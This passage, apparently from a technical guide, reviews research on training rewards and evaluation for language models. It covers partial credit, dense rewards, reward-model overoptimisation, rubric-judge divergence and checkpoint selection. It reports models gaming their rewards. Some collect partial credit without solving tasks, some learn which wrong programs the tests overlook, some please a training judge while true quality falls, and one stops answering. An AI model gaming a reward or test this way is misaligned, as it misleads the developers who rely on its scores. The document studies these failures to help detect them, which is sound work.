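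The order of the three rewards makes sense because they differ in how often they reward finishing. Exact match gives 0 to both wrong and unfinished answers, so finishing earns a reward only if the answer is right. Token-F1 gives partial credit to many wrong answers, and the floor gives some credit to every well-formed one. At the start of training, more than 60% of attempts hit the 8,192-token limit. By the end, about 1% did with either token-F1 reward, compared with 10% to 36% with exact match.

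Jayadas and colleagues propose a second cause. Exact match often gives all five answers in a group a score of 0, so GRPO makes no update. They didn't record how often this happened, but the exact-match runs had the smallest gradients with every seed, which is consistent with this explanation. They point out that larger groups might solve the problem as well as partial credit would.

The improvement is real, since users benefit when a model finishes its answers. But it is weak evidence that partial credit made the model better at searching or reasoning. An exact-match reward with a small penalty for not answering might have closed most of the gap, but the experiment didn't include one.

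### The exact-match run that recovered

Jayadas and colleagues had enough computing time to train with seed 44 for 310 steps, about one full pass through the data. Exact match did much better in this longer run.

| Training reward (seed 44) | Best score by step 180 | Best score by step 310 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 24.9% | 31.8% |
| Token-F1 | 31.8% | 35.2% |
| Token-F1 with floor | 30.8% | 30.9% |

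Exact match overtook token-F1 with the floor and halved the gap to plain token-F1, so training on it may just improve scores more slowly at first. The scores for the other two seeds cover only 180 and 230 steps, so we can't tell whether their exact-match runs would have recovered too. The finding that exact match is the worst reward therefore applies only to the first 180 steps, and a developer who has the compute for a full pass has only one run per reward as evidence.

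The scores are also somewhat too high, because each comes from the best of 18 to 31 checkpoints, and Jayadas and colleagues chose that checkpoint using the same questions on which they report the score. This probably favours unsteady runs. For example, the token-F1 run with seed 43 collapsed temporarily between steps 130 and 190, but its reported score comes from a better checkpoint. In the first 180 steps, token-F1 led exact match by 1.2, 1.9 and 6.9 points across the three seeds, and Jayadas and colleagues consider only the 6.9-point lead clearly larger than the effect of choosing checkpoints. That lead, from seed 44, shrank to 3.4 points with longer training.

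### A larger agent that stopped answering

An earlier experiment had the opposite result. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train two larger search agents, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. They tested the agents by average exact match on the same seven benchmarks.

| Training reward | 3B model | 7B model |
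|---|---|---|
| Token-F1 | 28.8% | 39.1% |
| Exact match | 29.7% | 42.2% |
| Token-F1 with penalties | 32.1% | 42.9% |

Plain token-F1 did worst because training with it collapsed. The models increasingly gave no answer, while the accuracy of the answers they did give stayed fairly stable. Xu and colleagues call this answer avoidance. They stopped it by deducting 0.1 when the model gave no answer and another 0.1 when it did not search.

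Their explanation is that a missing answer and a wrong answer both earn 0, so the model takes the easier option. But exact match also gives both 0, and it gives 0 to more wrong answers than token-F1 does, so this can't explain why the model collapsed when trained on token-F1 but not on exact match. In the smaller agent, plain token-F1 caused no such collapse, and exact match left the most questions unanswered. The two experiments used different models, algorithms, prompts and training questions, and nobody has yet shown which of these explains the different results.

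The success of token-F1 with penalties is also hard to interpret, because that reward differs from exact match both in giving partial credit and in penalising missing answers and searches. The comparison has no model trained with exact match and the same penalties, so the penalties might explain the whole 0.7-point lead at 7B. That lead is smaller than the 1.9 points Xu and colleagues gained by changing the prompt, and their results tables give one score per reward, with no spread across seeds. The failure of plain token-F1 at 7B is better supported, because the training curves show the collapse that caused it.

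In both experiments, models finished more often when the reward distinguished a wrong answer from no answer. The floor gives 0.1 for a well-formed wrong answer, and the penalty subtracts 0.1 for a missing one. Developers can add either to an exact-match reward without giving any credit for shared words.

### Test-case credit first, pass or fail afterwards

The share of test cases that a program passes is a natural form of partial credit in programming tasks. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied this form of credit in *RL Grokking Recipe* using DELTA, a collection of artificial programming problems designed as a successor to OMEGA. In one group of problems, based on a game called Manufactoria, the model programs a factory that sorts robots carrying strips of coloured tape. For example, the factory might have to accept only robots whose tape contains the pattern green, green, red, blue, blue.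 The researchers invented the programming language, so no model could have seen it in pretraining.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these pattern problems in 128 attempts each. Training with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress, because every answer scored 0. Training with test-case credit also failed. The average credit rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, while fewer than 1 program in 10,000 passed every test. A program can earn a good deal of credit without checking for the pattern. For example, if half the test tapes should be accepted, a program that accepts every tape earns 0.5.

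The researchers also used the two rewards in sequence, starting with a warm-up that gave credit for each test case passed and then switching to a pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. The pass rate then rose abruptly, and the final model solved all 100 held-out problems.

The arithmetic of GRPO helps explain this. Each training step used 48 questions with 16 answers each, for a total of 768 programs. If 0.2% of programs are correct, a step contains one or two on average, and a program that is the only correct one in its group of 16 gets an advantage of +3.87. The warm-up therefore only has to get the model to write a correct program occasionally.

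Test-case credit first helped the model improve, then left it stuck writing partly correct programs. It changed which policies the algorithm could find, but the best policy stayed the same because a program that passes every test earns the highest possible score under either reward. A developer who had only tried using test-case credit throughout training would have concluded that it was useless.

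The schedule failed on a harder group of Manufactoria problems, where test-case credit rose slightly and levelled off, and no program ever passed every test. Practice on related problems can sometimes replace the warm-up. A model first trained on a different kind of pattern matching later mastered the original problems, while one trained on number comparisons of similar difficulty did not.

The 100 held-out problems were the same kind as the training problems, so they are an in-distribution test. For out-of-distribution tests, Sun and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which the model wrote programs to simulate balls bouncing inside polygons. They trained the model on six kinds of scene at the easiest level and used the pass-or-fail reward throughout.

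| Test | Programs that passed every test case |
|---|---|
| Same kinds of scene and difficulty as in training | 70–85% |
| Exploratory: next level of difficulty | 50–75% |
| Exploratory: two levels harder | 15–50% |
| Exploratory: three levels harder | below 10% |
| Compositional: for example, a container that both rotates and moves | 60–70% |
| Transformative: for example, a ball whose path repeats perfectly | near 0% |

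Compositional generalisation was much better here than in OMEGA's mathematics problems. Sun and colleagues suggest that a program can often combine two skills by joining two pieces of code, whereas a mathematics problem may need a new idea to connect them. But no model in this experiment trained with test-case credit, so the results don't show whether it helps or harms generalisation. Finding out would require training a second model on the same scenes with a warm-up.

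### Partial credit for a single problem

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) designed partial credit for one contest problem, which is to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The left side factors into $(3x+2y)(4x-3y)$. The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51, but both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117.

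Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered this problem correctly in 3.9% of attempts. Training on the problem with a reward for the final answer alone raised the rate to 10.2%. Another copy was also rewarded for five steps in its working, such as finding the two factors and subtracting the repeated pair, which a larger language model checked. Each step earned between 0.05 and 0.25, with the most for the last step to discourage the model from stopping early. This copy answered correctly in 92.2% of attempts.

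The partial credit was based on steps in the known solution, so it gave the model information that the plain reward did not. Writing such steps for thousands of problems would be expensive, and some would be wrong. The model was trained and tested on the same single problem, so the experiment did not measure generalisation, even to another equation of the same type.

A shaped reward can give a misleading picture of progress. Clay and colleagues trained another copy of the model to avoid the right answer, then trained it with the partial-credit reward. Its average reward rose quickly to about 0.6, but it never gave the right answer in 128 attempts. The reward gives exactly 0.6 for the answer 118, which a model reaches by failing to subtract the repeated pair, and the credit for the five steps also adds up to 0.6.

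In a simpler task, the model had to produce a particular line from a film, and the shaped reward measured how closely its text resembled the line. Training raised Qwen3-1.7B's success rate from about 0.5% to 10.0% with the plain reward and to 48.8% with the shaped one. Qwen3-8B never produced the line before training and did not learn it with either reward, so the shaped reward did not always overcome a starting rate of zero. A model that already produced the line fairly often learned it less reliably with the shaped reward than with the plain one, probably because a near match received almost as much reward as an exact match.

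Clay and colleagues conclude that the starting success rate largely determines whether a plain reward works, but their results include an exception. Training with the plain reward raised the rate at which Qwen2-7B produced the film line from 3.5% to 99.9%, but raised its success rate on the contest problem only from 3.9% to 10.2%.

### Equal updates, equal tokens and equal time

Partial credit can take a lot of compute. Token-F1 takes almost no time to calculate, but judging the steps of a solution may require another model or many extra samples. Comparing two rewards after the same number of updates doesn't account for this extra compute.

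Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, measured how much the omission matters. They studied a dense reward, which scores separate parts of an answer. To compute it, they cut each answer at five points and had the model write four new endings from each. The share of correct endings estimates the chance of success from that point. The reward for each segment is the change in this chance over the segment, as in the potential-based bonus described earlier.

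The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with standard GRPO and, separately, with the dense reward, then tested both versions on 200 held-out MATH problems without choosing among checkpoints. The dense reward used 20 extra endings for each answer, which accounted for 91% of the tokens the model generated in training. A budget of 12.25 million tokens allowed 584 updates with standard GRPO and 50 with the dense reward.

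At equal updates, the dense reward led by 1.5 percentage points. At equal tokens, it trailed by 14.3 points in the first five pairs of runs and by 14.9 in twelve new pairs. At equal training time, it trailed by 7.8 points.

The token and time results differ because a computer can generate many endings at once, while an update is slow. Based on the reported times, an update took about 10 seconds with the dense reward and under 3 seconds without it. Each update with the dense reward used about 12 times as many tokens but took only about 4 times as long.

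Using fewer endings reduced the loss without removing it. The table gives accuracy with the dense reward minus accuracy with standard GRPO, in percentage points.

| Endings from each cut | At equal tokens | At equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| 2 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 4 | −14.9 | −7.8 |

Singh and colleagues also replaced the extra endings with a small predictor of success. One version finished 0.7 points ahead at equal tokens. Fitting the predictor increased training time by about a quarter, however, so that version finished 0.7 points behind at equal time.

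Even the lead at equal updates is fragile. In a separate comparison with a higher learning rate, adding the dense reward with a small weight made no clear difference to accuracy after equal numbers of updates, and a large weight lowered it by 12.4 points. On Qwen3-0.6B, doubling the learning rate of standard GRPO raised accuracy by 1.9 points, more than any gain from the dense reward. A new reward may therefore appear to help only because researchers tuned it more carefully than the baseline.

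A fair comparison of two training rewards keeps the training budget fixed, as well as the test questions and scoring rule. The budget should be measured in whatever limits the developer, which is usually computing time or money and seldom the number of updates. It should include generating samples that are later discarded and running any model that judges the answers.

For the small search agent, comparing runs at equal token counts instead of equal step counts would probably have favoured partial credit. By the end of the longest runs, the model trained with token-F1 used about 3,700 tokens per attempt, and the model trained with exact match used about 6,000. Over the same number of steps, the exact-match model therefore had a larger token budget, but it still scored lower.

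The losses that Singh and colleagues measured may not apply to much harder tasks. Their models, which had at most 4 billion parameters, could already solve some of the training problems, so standard GRPO had useful rewards from the start and extra updates helped. On the Manufactoria problems, extra updates with a pass-or-fail reward would have produced almost no improvement.

### When to use a shaped reward

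Before training, a developer can sample a few answers to each question to help decide whether to use partial credit. If many questions get both right and wrong answers, exact match already provides a signal, and partial credit is worth adding only if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. If nearly every question gets only wrong answers, partial credit is worth trying.

Next, the developer does a short training run and tracks the exact-match rate and the share of unanswered questions along with the reward. If the reward rises but the exact-match rate doesn't, the model is probably collecting partial credit. The Manufactoria result suggests switching to the plain reward at that point instead of giving up, if at least a few answers are fully correct. If the share of unanswered questions rises, a small penalty for not answering may be enough.

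### Whether the benefit reaches new kinds of question

The small search agent provides the best evidence on this question, because six of its seven benchmarks supplied no training questions. Averaging the published scores by benchmark type shows where partial credit helped. The scores come from the best checkpoint over the full length of each run, so they include the exact-match run's late recovery.

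| Benchmarks | Exact match | Token-F1 | Token-F1 with floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (used in training) | 9.5% | 12.8% | 11.0% |
| Three others that need several facts | 26.7% | 31.3% | 30.4% |
| Three that need one fact | 38.7% | 38.7% | 39.4% |

Partial credit helped on new benchmarks that, like MuSiQue, need several facts, but made almost no difference where one fact was enough. This fits the explanation based on unfinished answers, since a model is less likely to run out of turns when it needs only one fact. One of the three multi-fact benchmarks has only 125 questions, but without it token-F1 still leads exact match by 2.5 points, and token-F1 with the floor leads by 3.4.

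The results were less consistent for the larger agents. With the 3B model, token-F1 with penalties beat exact match by about 2 points on the two training benchmarks and by 2.6 on the other five. With the 7B model, it led by about 1.4 and 0.3 points, respectively.

The small agents trained with partial credit scored higher on new benchmarks, but they also did better on MuSiQue, so they may have learned more in the same number of steps rather than generalised better. Comparing runs with similar MuSiQue scores gives a rough check. The exact-match run that reached 11.0% on MuSiQue averaged 35.2% on the other six benchmarks. Two runs with the floor reached 11.7% and 12.1% on MuSiQue and averaged 35.6% and about 34% on the others. These few runs suggest, but only weakly, that partial credit helped the model learn the task sooner without improving transfer.

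## Using the training reward as the test

If the training reward differs from what the developer wants, a test score that uses the same reward contains the same error, even if the reward is good enough to train a model. The scoring gap is zero by construction, because $r$ and $s$ are the same function. A zero gap here shows only that the evaluator is not comparing the reward with anything else.

The clearest case where the training reward can safely be reused as the test is a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. If the goal is to prove given theorems, any proof that passes is a success, however odd. A complete answer key for questions with one short answer is nearly as good, apart from lucky guesses and errors in extracting the model's answer. In both cases the evaluator needs new questions but can keep the scorer. However, if someone translates a theorem into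 formal language incorrectly, the proof checker will accept proofs of the wrong statement.

Other scorers only approximate the goal. A reward model predicts which answers people would prefer. A judge model is a language model that grades answers, often against a list of criteria called a rubric. An incomplete test suite runs a program on only some of the inputs it might receive. All of these accept some bad answers, and training can make those answers more common.

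Suppose a test suite passes every correct program and 5% of wrong ones. A model that writes correct programs 40% of the time then has a pass rate of 43%, which is close enough for most purposes. After training, the model writes correct programs 45% of the time, but it has also learned what the tests overlook, and they now pass 80% of its wrong programs. Its pass rate is 89%. Checking the suite's accuracy on the untrained model's programs would have given no warning of this, because the suite stayed the same and only the programs changed.

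### Overoptimisation

As training continues, a stand-in reward may keep rising while performance on the real goal peaks and then falls, which is called overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid paying for huge numbers of human judgments, they replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

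They optimised in two ways, with PPO and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far each method had moved the model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of $\log(\pi_{\text{new}}/\pi_{\text{old}})$. For best-of-$n$ it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted these formulas to the gain in gold score:

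$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. In the second formula, the peak is at $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$.

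Gao and colleagues chose the formulas for their fit to the data rather than deriving them from a theory. But they chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000, which is good evidence for it in this setting. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails near the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies and more preference data led to higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A penalty for drifting from the original model worked like early stopping. It made the gold score level off sooner but didn't improve the score at any given distance from the original model. The researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

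Random error in the proxy can't easily explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then partly selects for noise that happens to raise the score, so the gold score still rises, but more slowly than the proxy score. If the noise and the gold score have equal variance, the gold score rises half as fast. A fall requires a different kind of error, for example one concentrated in the answers with the highest proxy scores.

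This is why a proxy's average accuracy is a poor guide to its safety. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the result of training depends on how accurate the proxy is among the best answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a proxy does no harm if it only adds the same constant to every true score. It also cites work on best-of-$n$ and similar methods in which an imperfect proxy can produce steady improvement, immediate decline, or a decline followed by a recovery, rather than a rise followed by a fall.

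### How much preference data helps

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. The reasoning starts from the fact that the best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution is at most about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the mean. Since $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, they can't support a gain larger than the best of $2M$ answers would give. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, moving further from the original model uses up more divergence than the data can justify.

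In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled $M$ pairs, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the two fit almost equally well. Growth in proportion to $M$ explained only 57.1%. Under either of the better formulas, the peak score rises slowly as data is added. Increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

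Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a policy, and their gold scorer was again a model. They increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a developer collects more comparisons on the same prompts.

### Rubrics and judge models

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same rise and fall in a more current set-up. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini graded each answer against a rubric. They tested the model every 20 steps on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 medical prompts with rubrics written by doctors. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another company, both graded the same test answers, with Claude as the gold judge.

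Both scores rose at first. Around step 240, the gold judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. In a parallel experiment on science questions, the gold score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. Both judges graded the same answers to the same questions, so changes in question difficulty can't explain the divergence.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues left out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so the model couldn't rely on any criterion always being rewarded. They scored all answers in a GRPO group on the same remaining criteria. The table shows average percentages over steps 400–600. The training reward is the score on the full rubric for training questions.

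| Criteria left out | Medical: training reward | Medical: gold score | Science: training reward | Science: gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 28.2 | 94.8 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 97.8 | 29.2 | 96.3 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 97.6 | 30.1 | 95.7 | 57.4 |

A developer who chose the medical model by training reward would have picked the one with the lowest gold score. In science, the training rewards differ by at most 1.5 points, while the gold scores differ by up to 7. The remedy only reduced the damage, since the two science runs that used it still fell 18.0 and 16.4 points from their peaks. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty rubrics before training, which developers could combine with this method.

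### The DR Tulu mismatch

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, report a mismatch between two training runs. DR Tulu is an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes long reports with citations. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with SFT, then with GRPO using a rubric reward. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, adding new criteria during training in response to the model's latest answers, and GPT-4.1-mini graded the answers.

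When they skipped SFT, the model reached a higher training reward but scored much lower on the benchmarks. It also searched far more often. Shao and colleagues suggest three explanations:

- The benchmark rubrics come from other sources, such as medical experts, and may cover qualities that the training rubrics rarely mention.
- The model may have learned to please GPT-4.1-mini, while the benchmarks use other judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1.
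- A weaker starting model may produce groups of answers that are all poor, so the judge ends up choosing between them on superficial features.

The researchers tested none of the three, and the method suggests a fourth. Each run generates new criteria from its own answers and keeps those on which the answers differ most. Two runs are therefore scored on different criteria, so their total rewards aren't strictly comparable. A fairer comparison would use only the initial rubrics, which stay fixed during training and which the researchers tracked separately.

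An evaluator could test the first two explanations by grading the same set of answers from each model under all four combinations of rubric and judge. The judge would be the likely cause if the model without SFT led whenever GPT-4.1-mini did the grading, and the rubrics would be the likely cause if it led whenever the training rubrics were used.

When runs started from the same model, improvements in reward usually came with improvements in benchmark scores. The training reward was therefore useful for monitoring a run, even though it misled the developers when they compared runs with different starting models.

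Even a weak judge could supply a useful reward. When Qwen3-8B replaced the GPT models as both judge and rubric writer, 1,000 steps of training raised the benchmark average from 53.9 to 58.3, compared with 59.6 when training used the GPT models. Other judges scored the benchmarks, so this result gives no reason to trust Qwen3-8B for the final evaluation.

### Implicit reward overfitting

Training reward and test score can also diverge when the scorer is a reliable answer check. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) compared standard GRPO with a version that repeatedly discards most of what the model has learned. Every 10 steps, they split the total change in each weight matrix into a sum of simple components, kept only the largest (the "rank-1" part), and continued training from there.

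Standard GRPO earned a much higher training reward, but its test accuracy was about the same. Ye and colleagues conclude that the discarded components raised the reward on the training questions without helping on new ones, which they call implicit reward overfitting. If they are right, the gap between training reward and test accuracy arises because the test questions are new, so changing the scorer wouldn't fix it.

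The evidence is thin. It comes from two models, each trained on a single dataset: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Countdown, a number puzzle, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K. The main comparison is between average reward during training and test accuracy. Showing overfitting directly would require scoring the finished models on training questions and new questions, with the same scoring rule and sampling method. Replacing the weights every 10 steps might also lower the average training reward simply by disrupting the model. Even if the researchers' interpretation is right, the extra reward under standard GRPO was useless rather than harmful, because test accuracy didn't suffer.

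The discarded components seem to have some use. The repeated replacement clearly lowered scores on a safety benchmark. In a separate test on a trained Qwen model, keeping only the rank-1 part lowered the safety score from 77.4% to 73.2% and the MMLU score from 74.3% to 71.2%. Ye and colleagues accept that their method isn't a practical improvement. Their experiment is a good reason to distrust a training chart, but only weak evidence that RLVR generally overfits.

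### Reward models as metrics

Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job, since both score a model's output. Yet researchers in the two fields mostly ignore each other's work. In Gehrmann's analysis, citations between the fields make up less than 10% of the total. As a result, researchers rediscover known problems, such as scorers that respond to superficial features.

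Two small tests support the argument, though unevenly. In the first, Gehrmann tried CometKiwi, a 550-million-parameter translation metric from 2022, on a reward-model benchmark where the task was to pick the translation that people had rated higher. CometKiwi did better than GPT-4o from English to Chinese (86% correct against 80%) but much worse from Chinese to English (59% against 77%). In the second test, the task was to judge whether an article supported its summary. A metric trained for this task had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgments, compared with at most 0.50 for general language models.

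A good metric can become a training reward, but the evaluator then needs a different metric for the test. Gehrmann argues that Goodhart's law limits how much the fields should share, since a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Early researchers ran into this problem when they used word-overlap metrics as rewards and got clumsy text with high scores.

A small experiment on GSM8K shows how using the training reward as the test can overstate improvement. A researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with a reward that counted a correct answer only if it appeared inside a requested tag. Accuracy by that measure rose from 10% to 27%, but use of the tag also rose, from 42% to 89%. When a separate judge model graded the final answers to 50 test questions, it marked 24 correct for the trained model and 23 for the untrained one.

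Another run used the most accurate of three extractors as its reward, which takes the last number in the response. The judge found only 16 correct answers from that model. The experiment had one seed and the judge graded only the model's most probable answers, so this result doesn't establish that accurate extractors make poor rewards. On randomly sampled answers, as in training, the model scored 32.5% and the untrained model scored 26.5%.

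### When an independent judge disagrees

A developer whose model scores badly with an independent judge can blame the judge, since judge models have biases and their scores, like the training reward, are only a proxy for quality. In *STAR-GRPO* (2026), the proposed method had a lower rubric score than ordinary GRPO (0.549 against 0.564) but a higher score from an independent judge (0.317 against 0.271). This could reflect less reward hacking, as the paper claims, or a shift towards outputs that the independent judge is biased towards.

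Yang and colleagues' partial answer for their own experiment is that a judge that is always too strict by the same amount would lower the whole curve but couldn't make it rise and then fall. They acknowledge that the gold judge's errors might change as the model's style changes, but point out that the model's later answers had become repetitive and template-like. That fits their explanation, but it would also fit a gold judge that marked answers down just for being template-like.

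The usual remedy is to use several scorers, which works only if they make different mistakes. In Gehrmann's summary test, the language models matched the human labels 70–74% of the time. If two such judges made independent mistakes, they would agree on about 60% of summaries, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 89%. Some of their apparent shared mistakes may be errors in the human labels, since the human annotators agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Even so, adding a second judge like these provides much less evidence than adding an independent one would.

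Repeating a grade with the same judge adds even less. When Shao and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the same HealthBench answers twice, the average scores were 37.7 and 37.5. The judge is consistent, but it could be making the same errors both times. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes using several reward models during training. That may produce a better model, but a scorer that contributed to the reward can no longer serve as an independent test. A judge that the developer used to choose the checkpoint also loses some of its independence.

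Human checks on a sample of answers can show whether a rise in a judge's pass rate reflects better answers, if the sample includes answers from both before and after training. Suppose a judge passes 60% of the untrained model's answers and 80% of the trained model's. For each model, people then read 100 answers that the judge passed and 100 that it failed, without knowing which model wrote them.

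| Model | Passed by the judge | Good answers among those passed | Good answers among those failed | Estimated share of good answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60% | 90% | 10% | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% |
| Trained | 80% | 70% | 10% | 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 58% |

The 20-point gain disappears. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) recommends tracking the false-pass rate, the share of bad answers that a judge passes. Here it rose from 14% on the untrained model's answers to 57% on the trained model's. People who checked only the untrained model's answers would have found the judge fairly reliable and accepted the whole gain.

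With these 400 readings, the difference between the two models has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points. The evaluator can therefore rule out a gain of 20 points, but would need several times as many readings to rule out a gain of 5.

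## When a fixed criterion is a defensible measure

A developer can't rank two models by their training rewards if one trained on exact match and the other on token-F1. The developer can compare them by scoring their answers to the same questions with one fixed criterion.

A fixed criterion also prevents anyone from choosing the measure after seeing the results. A developer with two question sets, three scoring rules and three values of $k$ for pass@k has 18 possible measures. If the new model is no better than the old one, and each measure independently has a 5% chance of showing a convincing lead by luck, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.95^{18} \approx 60\%$. Real measures overlap, so the true chance is lower, but the choice can still matter a lot. When Lyu scored identical outputs with several public extractors, the largest and smallest gains for the same models, test and prompt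 differed by a median of 15 percentage points.

Deciding early doesn't make a measure good, though. A developer could announce in advance that the score will be the number of commas in each answer, and apply that rule to every model. To conclude from a fixed criterion that model A is better than model B for some purpose, we need seven premises:

1. The scoring rule works equally well on every model's answers.
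2. Nobody used the test to train the models or to choose between checkpoints.
3. The score measures what the intended users need.
4. The questions are sound and leave room for better models to score higher.
5. Every model runs in the same surrounding software.
6. The criterion specifies how to count runs in which a model breaks the rules.
7. The likely error is smaller than the difference claimed.

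### Equal treatment

A scoring rule applied identically to every model can still favour one of them. For example, an extractor that accepted only boxed answers increased a measured gain from 9.8 points to 30.6. A simple check is to compare how often the extractor finds an answer in each model's outputs. In Lyu's main comparisons, the fixed extractor found one in 87% of the base models' outputs and 88% of the trained models'. Lyu excluded comparisons where the two rates differed by more than 20 points or either was below 50%. One base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was unusable because it nearly always wrote until it reached the token limit.

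Lyu's rule that a missing answer counts as wrong also matters here, because an extractor allowed to skip questions might raise its accuracy by skipping the hard ones.

A judge model may grade every answer and still favour one model, so there the evaluator has to compare false-pass rates instead.

### Adaptive reuse of a test

When a developer picks the best of $K$ checkpoints by their scores on the test questions, replacing $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln(K/\delta)$ in Hoeffding's inequality corrects for the selection. This correction assumes that the $K$ candidates don't depend on the test questions. But developers often reuse the test questions adaptively, changing the reward or the data after seeing a score, then training and testing again. Each new model then depends on the test questions through the earlier scores.

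*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how much repeated scoring against the same hidden labels can inflate results in a machine-learning competition. Entrants answer yes-or-no questions, and a public leaderboard shows their scores. An entrant who knows nothing about the subject can submit many sets of random answers, keep the sets that score at least 50%, and take a majority vote among them on each question. The kept sets agree with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 questions and 500 random submissions, the combined answers would score about 58% on the leaderboard, but still only 50% on new questions. For $K$ submissions and $m$ questions, the false gain grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{K/m}$.

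Their remedy, the Ladder, shows an entrant a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a margin $\eta$. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old score. Because scores run from 0 to 1, the best score can improve by $\eta$ only about $1/\eta$ times. A list of when those improvements came and how large they were therefore contains everything the entrant has learned from the leaderboard, and it takes at most about $(1/\eta + 2)\log_2(4K/\eta)$ bits. A short list means few possible models, so the proof can use the same kind of counting as the generalisation bounds for RLVR. With a suitable $\eta$, the error in the best score is at most of order

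$$\left(\frac{\ln(Km)}{m}\right)^{1/3},$$

which grows very slowly with the number of submissions.

The guarantee is weak for tests of ordinary size. With 5,000 questions and 100 submissions, the theorem allows an error of about 19 points at 95% confidence, even with the best choice of $\eta$. But ordinary reuse does much less harm than the attack. Blum and Hardt recalculated the results of a real competition with 1,785 usable submissions and found that the Ladder gave nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. Scores on the public questions also matched scores on questions the organisers had kept back, within the expected variation. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who only check whether a new model clearly beats their last one are already following something like the Ladder.

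This is somewhat reassuring for a developer who tests a handful of models, but a popular benchmark is at greater risk. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that if one participant holds many accounts, the number of questions needed for a given accuracy under the Ladder grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Hundreds of teams that publish their scores and copy each other's successful methods are somewhat like one participant with many accounts.

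### Choosing a checkpoint for an unfamiliar test

Selection is harder when the test is out of distribution, because it isn't obvious which questions to select on. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, studied this problem in image classifiers that are trained on several kinds of image and then tested on a new kind. They trained each method with 20 random settings and compared three rules for choosing among the results. The table gives accuracy on Colored MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits in which the relation between image and label changes between groups. Ordinary training minimises the average error. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features whose relation to the label stays the same across groups.

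| Images used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training groups | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training group in turn, left out of training | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Images from the test group | 58.5% | 70.2% |

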